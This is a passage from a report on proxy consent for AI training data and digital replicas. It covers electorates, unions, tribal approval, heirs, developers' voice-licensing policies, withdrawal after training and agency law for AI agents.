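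None of these ballots recorded consent, and the researchers often had to infer what people would accept. In CoVal, they assumed that a person accepted every answer she didn't flag, so silence again counted as a yes. In the kidney data, they counted a person as accepting any imaginary recipient who got a positive score based on her survey answers. The tests therefore show how the rules work on varied preferences, but not whether people would consider the results fair.

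### Who counts as one of the ten

Dong and colleagues start from a fixed list of voters, and the result can depend entirely on who is on it. In the hospital example, three patients out of ten could block the chatbot under the original veto. If the hospital also polls five people from a neighbouring town who approve of the chatbot, the three objectors, now out of fifteen, no longer can. Under the weighted rule, it takes more such people to override the objectors, but eight would be enough.

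In the Havasupai case, the outcome depends on who the voters are. If they are the members of the tribe, its objection to research on its origins decides the matter, but if they are all the residents of Arizona, the tribe's share of the vote is too small to block anything on a list of ordinary length. A better formula cannot settle which electorate is right. The argument for the smaller one rests on the tribe's right to govern itself and on the fact that the blood came from its members.

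Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, separates the choice of whose views to count, which he calls "standing", from the choices of how to find out those views and how to combine them. Standing means only that a person's views are counted, which is less than the authority to consent. Baum argues that designers can't leave standing to the voting process, because somebody must first decide who votes. His example is women's suffrage, which men in the United States and elsewhere had to vote for. Children pose the same difficulty now. About a quarter of the world's people are under 15, and an assembly of adults would decide about their pictures.

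Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) propose in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* that the public should decide democratically how much weight each group gets when a developer collects data or sets a model's goals, perhaps through a council with expert advisers. This is better than leaving the decision to engineers, but someone must still choose the council. Philosophers call this a regress, because each electorate needs an earlier one to authorise it. Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson (2021) argue that the regress can be solved. In practice, people usually stop it by starting with an institution that already has authority, such as a parliament, and correcting its mistakes later.

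The voters can be states instead of individuals. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) asks whether individuals or states should have representation in a vote on principles for AI. In Dong and colleagues' Moral Machine test, the voters were 137 countries, each with preferences averaged from the answers of its website visitors, so a country of half a million people counted as much as one of a billion.

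*Who Should Decide?* (2024) rejects, as a general principle, the popular idea that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. In an example it takes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, a woman's choice of husband may deeply affect the men she turns down, but they don't get a vote. Perhaps she should consider their feelings, but that doesn't mean sharing the decision with them. The paper argues that who should decide depends on the decision's purpose and the values at stake.

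Nozick's example also shows a limit on what a collective yes can do. If a photograph falls within one woman's personal domain, her neighbours' support for using it is irrelevant, however fairly their votes are added up. Dong and colleagues claim less for their method than the word "consent" suggests. They describe the result as a pre-selection that excludes indefensible options, and say that readers may think of it as "approval" instead. An assembly could use their rules to decide which requests companies may put to people, and each person could then answer for herself.

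The choice of voters matters most when nobody can find the people in the data, because the collective decision may then be the only one anyone makes. The start-up in Kyi and colleagues' scenario wants pictures from platforms that may have users in dozens of countries, but a national authority would draw its assembly from only one country. The assembly's members could refuse on behalf of their own country, but they have no better claim to agree for a user in Brazil than the people of the neighbouring town have to agree for the hospital's patients.

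## When a proxy and the person disagree, whose answer should stand?

A wife who consents for her unconscious husband may guess wrong about what he would want, and an assembly that consents for ten million people does so for some who would have refused. If a person is competent and can be reached, and the matter concerns only her, her answer should stand, because a proxy's role is to answer when she can't. It is harder to say whose answer should stand when she can't answer, when the matter also concerns other people, or when the law lets a group decide for its members.

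| Proxy | Source of authority | How to replace it | Usual conflict of interest | Can the person override it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent named by a patient | The patient's signed form | The patient names someone else, or a court steps in | May inherit, or be worn out by caring for the patient | Yes, while she has capacity |
| Relative ranked by law | A state statute | The patient names an agent, or a court appoints a guardian | The same | Yes, while she has capacity |
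| Guardian | A court order | The court | Fees and too many clients, if a professional | Only by persuading the court |
| Parent | Family law | A court, or the child's coming of age | Money, convenience, family secrets | In much research, by refusing assent; for online data, hardly at all |
| Heir | Inheritance | Seldom possible, unless someone buys the rights | Licence fees | Only by leaving binding instructions before death |
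| Union | A majority of the workers, and a statute | A vote | Members who want different things; the union's own earlier deals | Not on common terms of work, unless the contract leaves her the choice |
| Tribal government | The people's right to govern itself | An election | Income for the tribe, or its leaders' standing | She can refuse for herself; people dispute whether she can agree against its wishes |
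| Data trust | Each member's signature | Members leave, or a court replaces the trustees | The need to cover its costs by sharing data | Yes, by leaving, but not for data already used |
| Collecting society with an extended licence | Its members, and a statute for everyone else | Members vote; non-members can't | A larger catalogue earns more fees | Yes, by opting out |
| Consent assembly | A law, if a parliament passes one | A new lottery for each request | Little of its own, though applicants supply much of the evidence | By opting out, if lawmakers add that right |

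An override is useful only to someone who knows the proxy exists. A patient usually knows the sister who acts as her proxy, but a novelist abroad may never have heard of the society that licenses her books.

### How proxies go wrong

A proxy may be mistaken about what the person wants. Relatives mispredict a patient's treatment choices about a third of the time, mostly in good faith. The remedy is better evidence of the person's wishes, such as a letter or an earlier conversation. Replacing a relative with a stranger would probably make things worse.

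A proxy who will earn a fee may know exactly what the person wanted and still answer differently, so better evidence of the person's wishes doesn't solve the problem. Somebody has to remove either the fee or the proxy. Pope (2010) writes that a surrogate who exceeds her authority "can and should be replaced", but it matters who chooses the replacement. Some of the laws Pope describes let doctors pick a new surrogate when the first demands treatment the doctors think inappropriate, and the new one may then agree to withdraw it. In the best-known dispute, a Minnesota hospital asked a judge to replace Helga Wanglie's husband, who wanted doctors to keep her on a ventilator, but the judge chose him. A company is even less fit than a hospital to choose a new proxy after a relative has refused it a licence.

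Outsiders often can't tell whether a proxy made a mistake or acted for private gain. Greta Garbo's relatives may have judged her wishes well, misjudged them or hardly considered them, and their approval of the bearings advert would look the same in each case.

A majority can outvote a minority without anyone making a mistake or cheating. The 17.6% of eligible SAG-AFTRA members who voted for the 2026 film contract may all have voted sensibly for themselves. An actor who wanted something else would need a limit on what the majority may decide, because more honest negotiators wouldn't help her.

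A proxy can also be right at first and wrong later. Parents who let a company record their nine-year-old may have described her wishes accurately, but she may be appalled at nineteen. One simple remedy is to make permissions expire, as the Replica Studios agreement does with its one-year limit on voice models. This doesn't help in Margo's case, because she can no longer renew or withdraw permission.

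When someone proposes a use that nobody foresaw, the proxy's earlier answer doesn't cover it, however good her judgment was, and a new request is needed. The Havasupai council, for example, agreed to a study of diabetes and had said nothing about research on migration. *Cultural, ethical, legal, and social considerations in genomics research with Indigenous Peoples* (Cohen, McWhirter and colleagues, 2026), a review of 186 papers, describes a comparison in which Native Hawaiians were significantly more likely than others to want researchers to ask again before reusing samples. Past discrimination was one influence on their answers, so a proxy who doesn't share that history may underrate how much a new request matters.

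### The case for binding people who object

In J.I. Case, the U.S. Supreme Court refused to put workers' individual contracts ahead of the union's bargaining, even though nobody had shown that the company forced workers to sign them. The court reasoned that one worker's higher pay is often "earned at the cost of breaking down some other standard" that protects the rest. A worker who prefers to bargain alone can vote against the union, "but the majority rules". A game studio could do something similar with voices, paying the first ten actors well for unrestricted licences and then offering the others much less because it no longer needs them. Kyi and colleagues draw on Zong's related argument that one person's refusal doesn't change how a company collects data from everyone else.

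This argument justifies minimum terms better than it justifies consent on a dissenter's behalf. It gives a union good reason to stop a member from selling her voice too cheaply, since that undercuts her colleagues, but not to license the voice of a member who refuses, since her refusal undercuts nobody. The court accepted that a collective contract may set only minimum terms and leave the rest to individuals.

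Another argument comes from shared data, which can't always follow everyone's wishes at once. If five friends appear in a photograph and one objects to posting it, either she gets her way or the other four do. Kyi and colleagues cite a study in which people negotiated over privacy preferences and reached agreement in 97.5% of the scenarios, in just over three minutes. For a photograph, asking the friends to negotiate may be quicker than devising a rule, and blurring one face will often satisfy everybody.

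Large groups can't talk things through like this. Suppose 100 households share a lane, and each has a 99% chance of agreeing to a camera that counts traffic. The chance that all of them agree is only about 37%, and the last household to agree could demand money for its consent. Requiring unanimity would block many things that almost everyone wants. But this is a problem only when a project must include everyone or no one. A developer that collects recordings from a million speakers loses very little by leaving out those who refuse.

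### Rights that a majority does not have

A majority has only the combined authority of its members. Ten neighbours who each control the use of their own face cannot together consent to the use of an eleventh neighbour's face.

American labour law partly follows this reasoning. In *Barrentine v. Arkansas-Best Freight System* (1981), truck drivers sued for unpaid wages after their union contract's grievance procedure had failed them. The U.S. Supreme Court let the suit continue because the right to a minimum wage belongs to individual workers, and a union cannot bargain it away.

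Such a right can still be hard to use, as in the U.S. Supreme Court case *14 Penn Plaza LLC v. Pyett* (2009). With the union's consent, the owner of a New York office building hired a security contractor, and the night watchmen's employer then reassigned them as porters and cleaners. The watchmen believed this was age discrimination and asked the union to challenge it. The union took their claims to arbitration but withdrew them, because it had agreed to the new contractor and thought it could not legitimately object to the result. The watchmen sued, but their union contract required all discrimination claims to go to arbitration.

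The court upheld that clause by five votes to four. It held that a union may agree on where its members bring such claims, though nobody can waive in advance the right to be free from discrimination. It added that members can sue a union that represents them unfairly. It did not decide whether this union could also keep the claims out of arbitration. Justice David Souter, dissenting, quoted an earlier ruling that the law against job discrimination concerns "not majoritarian processes, but an individual's right".

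The dissent seems right, at least for cases like this one. The union had agreed to the change that the watchmen were complaining about, so it was badly placed to control their complaint. Even when a group settles common terms, a member needs a way to press her own claim without going through the group's officers.

### Two-level consent and its price

Two-level consent requires a yes from both the group and the individual, which avoids choosing between them. Cohen and colleagues advise researchers to ask a community's governing organisation before they approach individuals or a national ethics committee. *From biocolonialism to emancipation*, an article on research with Indigenous Australians, adds that community consent protects members who aren't in a study but share genetic information with those who are. Researchers seldom ask for it. *A Systematic Review Exploring Empirical Pharmacogenomics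 Research Within Global Indigenous Populations* found that researchers had sought approval from Indigenous boards or leaders in only four of its 16 quantitative studies of how genes affect people's response to medicines.

All of Us, a US National Institutes of Health (NIH) programme that aims to collect health data from at least a million people, shows how requiring a group's permission as well as the individual's can limit recruitment. The programme agreed not to recruit on tribal land without the tribe's permission, though Native Americans could still join elsewhere or online by their own consent.

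USET SPF (2023), an organisation that advocates for 33 tribal nations, told NIH that a member's own consent was not enough, wherever she lived, because research on citizens can affect the whole nation. It wanted Native participants to opt in again, and it wanted review boards designated by the tribes to approve the research. It also asked what rules NIH would follow with citizens of another sovereign nation. This comparison partly weakens its case, since NIH would need French permission to recruit in France but not to enrol a French citizen living in Chicago. But France is much less threatened than a tribal nation by a paper about its citizens' genes.

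According to the All of Us Research Program's *Working with All of Us data*, getting approval from every tribe was not feasible because the United States recognises 574 tribes, some have no review board, and the programme lacks the resources to track each participant's tribe.

The All of Us Research Program's *2023 Tribal Consultation Report* explains that the programme kept Native participants' data out of the database it opened to researchers in May 2020. In 2021 the programme gave those participants six months to withdraw, treating silence as a wish to stay. The next year, tribal advisers urged it to keep withholding the data until it had a better review process, and it later set late 2024 as the release date. The volunteers bore the burden of the delay, waiting more than four years for outside researchers to use their data.

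Consultation had also gone badly. No elected tribal leader attended the 2023 meeting, and only two letters came in. The low response does not necessarily mean that the tribes were indifferent. *A systematic review of responsible stewardship of research and health data* reports that recruiters had begun work in areas with large Native populations before anyone consulted the tribal governments.

*Australia*, an article on that country's rules for sharing genomic data, reports that fear of doing harm has kept Indigenous Australians out of much genomic research, which makes the findings less relevant to them.

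All of Us is now making the data available, but it hides participants' tribal affiliations from researchers unless the tribe agrees. The tribe controls the use of its name and recruitment on its land, while each participant controls her own records. This division seems better than giving both a veto over everything. It doesn't fully answer USET SPF, since a damaging claim about Native Americans in general can hurt tribes even if no paper names them. But the programme prohibits stigmatising research.

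Two-level consent takes less work when the group decides once and leaves later decisions to individuals. SAG-AFTRA explains that studios own the replicas they make from an actor's work on a film, and that her right to refuse their use is an exception the union won through bargaining. Without the union's agreement, she would have had less to decide. The union negotiates every few years, and an actor who is willing to have her replica used doesn't have to wait for a committee each time.

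### Whether a no needs less authority than a yes

A company can usually recover from wrongly accepting a proxy's no, but not always from wrongly accepting a yes. How much this matters depends on the stakes. Suppose a relative's yes is right 68% of the time, roughly the accuracy researchers found for treatment choices. Acting on it helps in 68 cases out of 100 and harms in 32. Judged by results alone, it is worthwhile only if an unwanted use harms the person less than about 2.1 times (68/32) as much as a welcome use benefits her. A relative's yes to a company training on her messages fails this test, because most people gain almost nothing from the training and some would mind a great deal. A yes to a blood transfusion usually passes, because the transfusion may save her life.

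Lawlor (2016) argues in *Cake or death?* that people confuse several different asymmetries between consent and refusal. In one of them, an adolescent has a right to consent to treatment but no right to refuse it. This rule has some logic, because a doctor has already judged that the treatment would be good for her. A company that wants her data has made no such judgment, so the rule gives it no reason to discount her refusal.

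*Refusals and Requests in Defense of Consistency* asks why doctors should respect a patient's refusal of helpful treatment but may deny her request for harmful treatment, when both decisions are equally autonomous. One answer is that a refusal only requires the doctor to leave her alone. A proxy's refusal usually requires no more than that, which is a reason to accept it readily.

Sometimes, though, a proxy's refusal interferes with the wishes of the person the proxy is supposed to protect. A daughter might try to stop her competent father from recording his memoirs with an AI company. Her refusal should carry no weight against his consent, however cautious it sounds. A tribe's objection to a willing member joining a general health study deserves more weight, because the results may affect other members, but I would not let it override her consent to the use of her own records.

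People without capacity can also refuse. In *The Moral Significance of Non-Autonomous Refusals of Medical Treatment*, Jenkins (2015) objects to letting a surrogate's consent automatically override such a refusal. If a man with dementia keeps pushing the microphone away, his daughter's signature shouldn't settle whether a company may record him. Doctors might have to override his protests to save his leg, but no recording is that urgent.

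### One genome, eighteen relatives

A person who consents only for herself sometimes still discloses things about others. Nearly all DNA is the same in everyone, and relatives are more alike in the small part that varies. Visscher, Medland and colleagues (2006), in *Assumption-Free Estimation of Heritability*, measured how much of the genome 4,401 pairs of siblings had inherited in common. The average was 49.8%, and the pairs ranged from 37.4% to 61.7%, so half is a good estimate for almost any pair.

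Suppose a woman publishes her genome, and it contains one copy of a variant that raises the risk of a disease and is carried by one person in 1,000. Leaving aside new mutations, the chance of carrying it is one in two for each of her two parents, two siblings and two children, one in four for each of her four nieces and nephews, and one in eight for each of her eight first cousins. On average, five of these 18 relatives carry the variant, compared with 0.018 of 18 strangers. An insurer that identified her brother could raise its estimate of his chance of carrying it from one in 1,000 to one in two without asking him for anything.

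A veto for every relative would go too far. If each of the 18 had a 95% chance of agreeing, all of them would agree only about 40% of the time. Her genome also shows exactly which variants she carries but only the odds that her relatives carry them, so her claim to decide is stronger than theirs. They could reasonably expect her to warn them, listen to their objections and keep her name off the data.

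In *Ragnhildur Guðmundsdóttir vs. The State of Iceland* (2003), a relative had a stronger claim because her own privacy was at stake. A 1998 law allowed a private company to build a national database from medical records unless patients opted out. Guðmundsdóttir wanted to keep out the records of her father, who had died in 1991. The Icelandic Supreme Court held that she could not opt out on his behalf, because personal rights generally lapse at death. But she could object on her own behalf, because his records might reveal hereditary traits they shared. She won because the law did too little to prevent identification. The company would receive an encrypted identity number, but a patient's age, town and profession might be enough to identify him.

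The court considered what the daughter could claim for herself, and so avoided deciding who could speak for her dead father. The case was easier than some because he had died before anyone could ask him about the database, and his two sons supported the lawsuit in writing. If he had consented in writing, or one of his sons had wanted the records included, the court would have had to weigh her privacy against those wishes.

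### Several proxies, or none

A 16-year-old Navajo actress might have several proxies at once. Her parents could permit a studio to make a digital replica of her, her union would set the terms, and the Navajo Nation could object to genetic research on its people. These claims hardly conflict, because each proxy has authority over different matters. Her parents can let the studio copy her face without the tribe's permission, but they can't let it use the tribe's ceremonial songs.

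Conflicts are more likely between proxies with the same scope. When a patient's adult children disagree, doctors prefer a consensus, but some US states let doctors follow the majority, according to the MSD Manual's *Consent and Surrogate Decision Making*. A majority vote is a tolerable way to decide about a ventilator, because somebody must decide soon, but a poor way to decide about licensing their mother's voice, which can wait. The children would also be voting about something that belongs to her, unlike workers voting on a contract for their own jobs.

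Some people have no proxy. The All of Us Research Program's *Information for American Indians and Alaska Natives* includes members of tribes that no government recognises and people with Native ancestry but no tribe. If researchers needed tribal approval for every Native participant, these people would either be unable to take part or depend on governments they cannot vote for. Competent adults among them can answer for themselves.

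A stranger in the background of an old photograph may be impossible to find, and nobody has authority to answer for him. The law may still allow a company to use the picture, but the company can't claim that he agreed. US research rules require an independent advocate for some children in state care, and a similar advocate could at least object on his behalf.

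## Which proxies should an AI developer accept, and for what?

A developer often has to decide whose signature to accept long before a court considers the question. A start-up that wants to use a dead actor's voice may hear from his son, his former agent and a collector who owns recordings of him. The big AI companies' published rules give little help in choosing between these people.

### What developers ask for now

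OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid customers to use someone's likeness or voice without that person's consent in ways that could confuse people about what is authentic. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) require "express consent and all necessary rights" before a customer reproduces anyone's voice with its voice-creation tool. Neither document mentions estates, parents or unions, so customers have to guess whether "all necessary rights" includes a licence from an heir. OpenAI was clearer in October 2025, when estates could ask it to keep a likeness out of Sora. In a joint statement with Martin Luther King's estate, quoted by Fortune (2025), it said that public figures "and their families should ultimately have control" over the use of their likeness.

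Microsoft's procedure for custom voices accepts consent only from the speaker. *Add voice talent consent to the professional voice project* tells customers to upload a recording in which the speaker gives her name, names the company, and acknowledges that it will create and use a synthetic version of her voice. Microsoft also uses the recording to check that she is the person in the training audio. The recording is good evidence that she knew about the plan, but because the speaker must make it herself, a son can't consent this way for his dead father.

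ElevenLabs, which sells synthetic speech, accepts estates as proxies. Its *Text to Speech with famous voices, officially licensed* offers the voices of Judy Garland, the physicist Richard Feynman and the Brazilian newsreader Cid Moreira, among others, and the rights holder approves each project. ElevenLabs' *Terms of Service (non-EEA)* (2026) are much looser for everyone else, letting a user upload her own voice or one she is "authorized to share" if she promises that she holds the necessary rights.

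Hobbes put the risk of a false claim to authority on whoever relied on it, but under a rule like this one much of that risk falls on the person whose voice is uploaded, who may never find out. If she does, she can report it through a form linked from ElevenLabs' *Prohibited Use Policy* (2026). Sora also relied on users' word. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content*, anyone who uploaded a picture of other people to make a video had to attest that those people had agreed.

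A technical check can replace some of this trust. *Voice Cloning with Consent*, from the AI model host Hugging Face, describes a gate that unlocks a cloning program only after the speaker says a new sentence naming the program directly into a microphone. Hugging Face acknowledges that someone could fake the sentence with another voice generator. Like Microsoft's recording, the gate can confirm who is speaking but can't assess a guardian or an executor.

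### Six checks for a proxy

The six checks below are this report's synthesis of the rules that hospitals, research boards, unions and courts apply to proxies. No regulator has adopted them as a set.

A developer should first ask to see the source of the proxy's authority, such as a signed form, court order, will or election result. It should then check what that authority covers, because a daughter who can make her father's medical decisions may have no authority over the use of his voice. The permission the proxy gives should name the product, the uses and an end date. Microsoft already limits use in a similar way, allowing customers to use a custom voice only for the purposes they registered and Microsoft approved, according to its *Limited Access*.

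The proxy also needs information, including whether the model will be able to imitate the speaker and who else will get it. Kaminski's *Voices In, Voices Out* reviewed several recent legal rules on involving affected people in AI governance and concluded that none adequately provides the transparency and expertise those people would need. A developer could fill the gap by paying for an independent expert, as long as the proxy chooses the expert.

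The developer should check for a conflict of interest by asking what the proxy gains from consenting or refusing. PYMNTS's *ElevenLabs Lets Brands Rent History's Most Famous Voices* reports that ElevenLabs works with CMG Worldwide, an agency that manages the estates of many dead celebrities. Such an agency presumably earns more if it licenses more. That doesn't disqualify it, but a developer that gets a yes from a paid proxy should look for other evidence of what the dead person wanted, such as a will or an old interview.

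A proxy is accountable if the people it represents can challenge or replace it. Kaminski and Malgieri's *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* (2025) surveys American and European laws that provide for consulting the groups an AI system affects. Almost none of these laws explain what it means to represent a group, which in practice leaves companies, officials and campaigners to decide. For example, a Colorado law on facial recognition set up a task force with one member to represent all "disproportionately impacted communities". Other rules treat a diverse workforce as a source of affected people's views. Kaminski and Malgieri object that one employee from a marginalised group doesn't necessarily speak for it. She also can't easily contradict her employer.

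Finally, the developer should check whether anyone can withdraw the permission. The proxy should be able to, and so should the represented person if she recovers, comes of age or finds out about it.

A developer should apply these checks separately rather than add them up into a score. If the proxy lacks authority, or the use falls outside its scope, the proxy's consent doesn't permit the use, even if the proxy is honest and well informed. Missing information is easier to fix, because the developer can explain and ask again. A conflict of interest or weak accountability calls for a narrower permission or a second person's agreement.

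### Enough, not enough, or only advice

Even when a proxy passes every check, its consent may be enough by itself, may be necessary alongside someone else's, or may count only as advice. The table shows which of these holds for four things a developer or its customers might want to do.

| Use | Whose yes can be enough | Whose yes is needed but not enough | Who can only advise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on someone's recordings or writing | An agent the person appointed for this; an heir, if the dead person left no refusal | A people's own government, for an archive in its language; a parent, alongside the child's assent | Relatives of a competent adult; well-known members of a community |
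| Making a digital replica | The same | A union that sets minimum terms; a parent, alongside the child's assent and only until the child is 18 | Relatives of an adult who may recover |
| Monitoring workers | A union or works council, for rules that must be the same for everyone | A union, for fingerprints, face scans and voiceprints | A staff committee that the employer picked |
| Releasing a system that puts the public at risk | Nobody | Nobody | Citizens' panels; groups the system may harm |

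The table applies only when a proxy agrees. If a proxy whose authority is in doubt refuses training or a replica, the developer should normally stop until it knows more.

The row on monitoring leaves out the employer because the employer is the one who wants to monitor. Software companies nevertheless rely on employers to report that workers agree. Under OpenAI's terms, the administrators of a company's ChatGPT workspace may be able to read what employees type, and the company is responsible for obtaining "all necessary consents" from them. A developer that sells monitoring software could instead ask whether the workers have a union or works council, and request a copy of its agreement with the employer.

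Some workplace monitoring should be off limits even if a union agrees to it. OpenAI forbids customers to infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons, and makes no exception for consent. This seems right, because employees can seldom refuse freely. A union could trade its members' privacy from emotion-reading cameras for a pay rise, and an individual worker couldn't easily protect that privacy either.

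### A broadcaster's archive

Suppose a developer offers a regional radio station a fee to train a speech model on its archive, which holds 10,000 hours recorded since the 1950s. The station owns the recordings and can license its copyright in them. But it has no general authority to consent on behalf of the people whose voices were recorded, and the fee gives it a reason to interpret its old release forms broadly. Someone who signed a form in 1974 probably agreed to a broadcast and perhaps some repeats.

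Before writing to anyone, the developer has to decide what the model will do. A program that turns speech into text intrudes less on a speaker than one that can talk in her voice, and many people would agree only to the first. The developer should ask about each separately. If the developer can't prevent the model from imitating the people in the archive, it has to tell them.

The station's current presenters have a union and can also answer for themselves, so the union should negotiate pay and limits, and then each presenter should get her own consent form. A clause reserving the station's right to direct its employees, like the one in the Roosevelt University case, wouldn't be enough. A presenter who retired in 1995 has left the bargaining unit, so the developer should write to her directly. Suppose presenters are the only speakers in 6,000 of the archive's 10,000 hours, and those who agree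 account for four-fifths of that time. The developer could then start with 4,800 hours while it looks for everyone else.

Many of the dead speakers will be people like a farmer who described a flood for three minutes in 1974. A famous newsreader's heirs are easy to find, but the farmer's grandchildren may not know that the recording exists. The developer could search for a reasonable time, publish a list of names and programmes, and leave out anyone who left a refusal or whose family objects. If nobody answers, the law may still let the developer train the text program on the recording. The developer should then note that it used the recording without consent, and should not make a replica of the speaker.

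A girl who phoned a children's quiz in 1988, when she was nine, is now 47. Her mother gave permission for the quiz but can't extend it to model training now that her daughter is an adult, so the developer needs to ask the daughter herself. Leaving out recordings of speakers who are still children would be simplest.

The developer needs consent at two levels to train on the programmes in an Indigenous language. The people's government, or an institution it names, decides whether anyone may train on the collection, and living speakers then decide about their own recordings. If two peoples speak the language, each can decide only about its own members' programmes. Either people may refuse, as Te Hiku Media did when technology companies tried to buy its data, or may prefer to build the software itself.

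Many recordings will need consent from several parties. In a 1988 programme, for example, a unionised presenter might interview an elder, who has since died, while her eight-year-old grandson sings in the background. The developer would need consent from the presenter, the elder's heir, the government of the elder's people and the grandson, who is now in his forties. If only the presenter refuses, the developer can cut his questions and keep the rest. If the government refuses, the developer can't use any of the programme, even if the other three agree.

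### What withdrawal can mean after training

If everyone agrees but the grandson changes his mind after the developer trains its model, what he can get back depends on what the developer has made from his voice.

A replica of one person is usually separate from the rest of a company's system, so the company can switch it off. ElevenLabs lets users request the deletion of voice models made from their recordings. On OpenAI's Sora, people could create a character with their own face and voice for others to use in videos, and could revoke access at any time. Deleting a replica doesn't withdraw the adverts already made with it, which is one reason to license replicas for a fixed period.

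Recordings that helped to train a general model are much harder to withdraw. Outside Europe, ElevenLabs' users grant it a "perpetual and irrevocable" licence to their recordings. They may opt out of training at any time, but this doesn't affect earlier uses or "materials resulting from" them, so a user can keep her voice out of future models but can't remove it from those already trained on it.

A developer can also block outputs that sound like a particular speaker, though his recordings will still influence the model. Retraining the model without them removes that influence but may cost nearly as much as the original training. Some newer methods that adjust the trained model to "unlearn" particular data cost less, but it is hard to verify that they have removed everything.

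A developer can reduce the retraining that withdrawals require by planning for them. It might divide its data into 20 equal parts, train a separate model on each, and combine their answers. If one speaker withdraws and all his recordings are in one part, the developer retrains only one of the 20 models. This advantage shrinks quickly as more people withdraw. If 20 randomly chosen speakers withdraw together, their recordings will be spread over about 13 parts on average, so the developer has to retrain nearly two-thirds of the models. Combining small models also usually gives worse results than training one large model.

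Processing withdrawals in batches therefore makes sense. The developer could promise to delete the recordings within a month, leave them out of the next version, and retire the current version by a stated date. Without that date, it could keep selling the old model for years. It should make these promises before anyone agrees, because "you can withdraw at any time" would mislead a speaker who thinks it means her voice will be removed from the model.

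A proxy should have less power than the speaker to give permission that can't be withdrawn. An adult may reasonably grant a permanent licence to her own voice. But if her brother uploads her recordings under terms like ElevenLabs', he grants that licence for her, although she could have decided for herself. Unless she has expressly authorised a permanent licence, a proxy should be able to agree only for a limited period and only to uses the developer can later stop.

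A person has a much stronger claim to immediate retraining if the proxy never had authority. If the station's manager signed for the grandson, for example, the grandson isn't withdrawing consent, because he never gave any. The Edmodo settlement is a precedent for this claim.

### Consent as cover for a decision already made

Critics of participation object that a company decides what it will build, finds a friendly organisation to approve it, and points to the approval when people complain. The six checks could make things worse by letting the company advertise that it passed them.

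In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), the planner Sherry Arnstein argued that taking part is worth little unless it shifts power. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, notes that she called the emptier forms "tokenism" and "manipulation". More recently, *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) concludes that companies' established ways of involving outsiders largely don't contribute to responsible AI. This finding covers involvement in general, which is often little more than customer research, so it doesn't show that asking for consent is useless. But it does suggest that companies won't make consultation a real check on their decisions by default.

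Kaminski and Malgieri found that most of the laws they surveyed only encourage companies to consult affected people, with phrases such as "where appropriate", and that none requires a company to follow the advice it gets. They warn of "participation-washing", and of people who stop taking part once they see that nothing changes. Under Colorado's 2024 AI act, as they read it, a company could defend itself against the state attorney general by showing that it had followed a recognised risk framework. If a community objected during the company's risk assessment, the attorney general might never hear about it.

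The best test of whether consent was real is what the developer would have done after a refusal. If it had already trained the model or announced a launch date, it would probably have changed nothing. A developer should therefore ask while it can still leave the data out, and publish the names of everyone it asked, including those who refused. Without that list, it could go from one organisation to the next until one agreed. Kaminski and Malgieri suggest that regulators could make companies report when they override an objection, or give affected groups a veto.

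Kaminski and Malgieri also see a problem with payment. People whom a developer hires to represent a community may find it hard to oppose the developer, but volunteers may not have the time. The two favour public funding, which could come from fines on technology companies or a special tax. Stronger rights of participation could still let well-funded groups crowd out weaker ones, but a public fund would at least stop the developer from choosing its own critics. Without one, the developer could pay representatives a fixed sum in advance, whatever they decide.

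### Risks to the public

Another objection is that consent is the wrong tool for risks that fall on everyone. Nobody asks pedestrians to consent before a new car model goes on sale. Instead, legislators set safety standards, regulators enforce them, and injured people can sue. An AI system that might help someone attack a power grid endangers people in every country, and no union, estate or citizens' panel has the authority to accept that risk for them.

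The objection is right about consent, and some company rules already reflect it. Microsoft's April 2024 *Code of conduct for Azure AI Speech text to speech* bars customers from simulating politicians' voices "even with their consent". A senator can waive her right to her voice, but she can't waive voters' interest in knowing whether she is the one speaking. Similarly, OpenAI forbids customers to build facial-recognition databases without the consent of the people in them, but bans real-time identification of people in public spaces outright. A database could in principle contain only people who agreed, whereas a camera in a station captures whoever walks past.

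Affected people should still have a role, because legislators need to learn who will be harmed and how, and the people at risk often know first. Kaminski and Malgieri call participation necessary but not sufficient, and want it combined with audits, regulators and individual rights. They propose a group right to contest an AI system after its release. If enough people contested the system's decisions, the developer would have to reassess the risks, and if still more did, the regulator could recall the system. People would not have to give anyone permission in advance, and a developer could not treat one organisation's approval as everyone's.

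People who complain may not represent everyone a system affects. Kaminski and Malgieri cite a French study that found that people who complain to data-protection authorities are mostly well-educated men with good incomes. They conclude that a lack of complaints doesn't show that a system is acceptable. Regulators would have to look for harm among people who don't complain.

Where no law yet covers a risk, a developer can learn from a public consultation and change its plans, but it shouldn't describe the result as the public's consent. A government acting within its own territory is the closest thing to a valid proxy for people exposed to a public risk. For example, a city council that controls its streets can let a company test driverless buses there, and voters can remove the councillors if the test goes badly. A council can't accept the risks of a model that anyone in the world can download,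 because the model can affect people who live elsewhere and can't vote in the council's elections.

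## What should an AI agent do when someone says they speak for another?

An AI agent that runs errands for one user may have only a single line of chat by which to judge a claim to speak for someone else, while a developer buying recordings can spend weeks checking a proxy's authority. Suppose a woman's agent reads her email, logs in to websites and sends files for her. She types "my father agreed, send his medical records" and gives an address.

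When a woman gives an AI agent instructions about her father's records, the agent has to settle whether it may act for her and whether she may decide who sees the records. Her instructions largely settle the first question but not the second, though the two are easy to confuse.

"My father agreed" is also ambiguous. It may mean that he chose to share these records with this recipient and his daughter is passing on his message. In that case she decides nothing, and the agent needs to know whether her report is accurate. Or it may mean that he told her to deal with his health paperwork and she has decided to share the records. She is then his proxy, and the agent also needs to know which decisions he left to her.

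### Actual and apparent authority

Agency law governs when one person's acts count as another's. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) quotes the standard American definition, under which agency arises when one person agrees to have another act on their behalf and under their control, and the other accepts.

A representative has actual authority to do what she reasonably believes the person she represents wants her to do, based on what he has said to her or done. If the father asked his daughter to sort out his appointment with a heart specialist, she probably has actual authority to send the referral letter but not the notes of a psychiatrist he saw in the 1990s.

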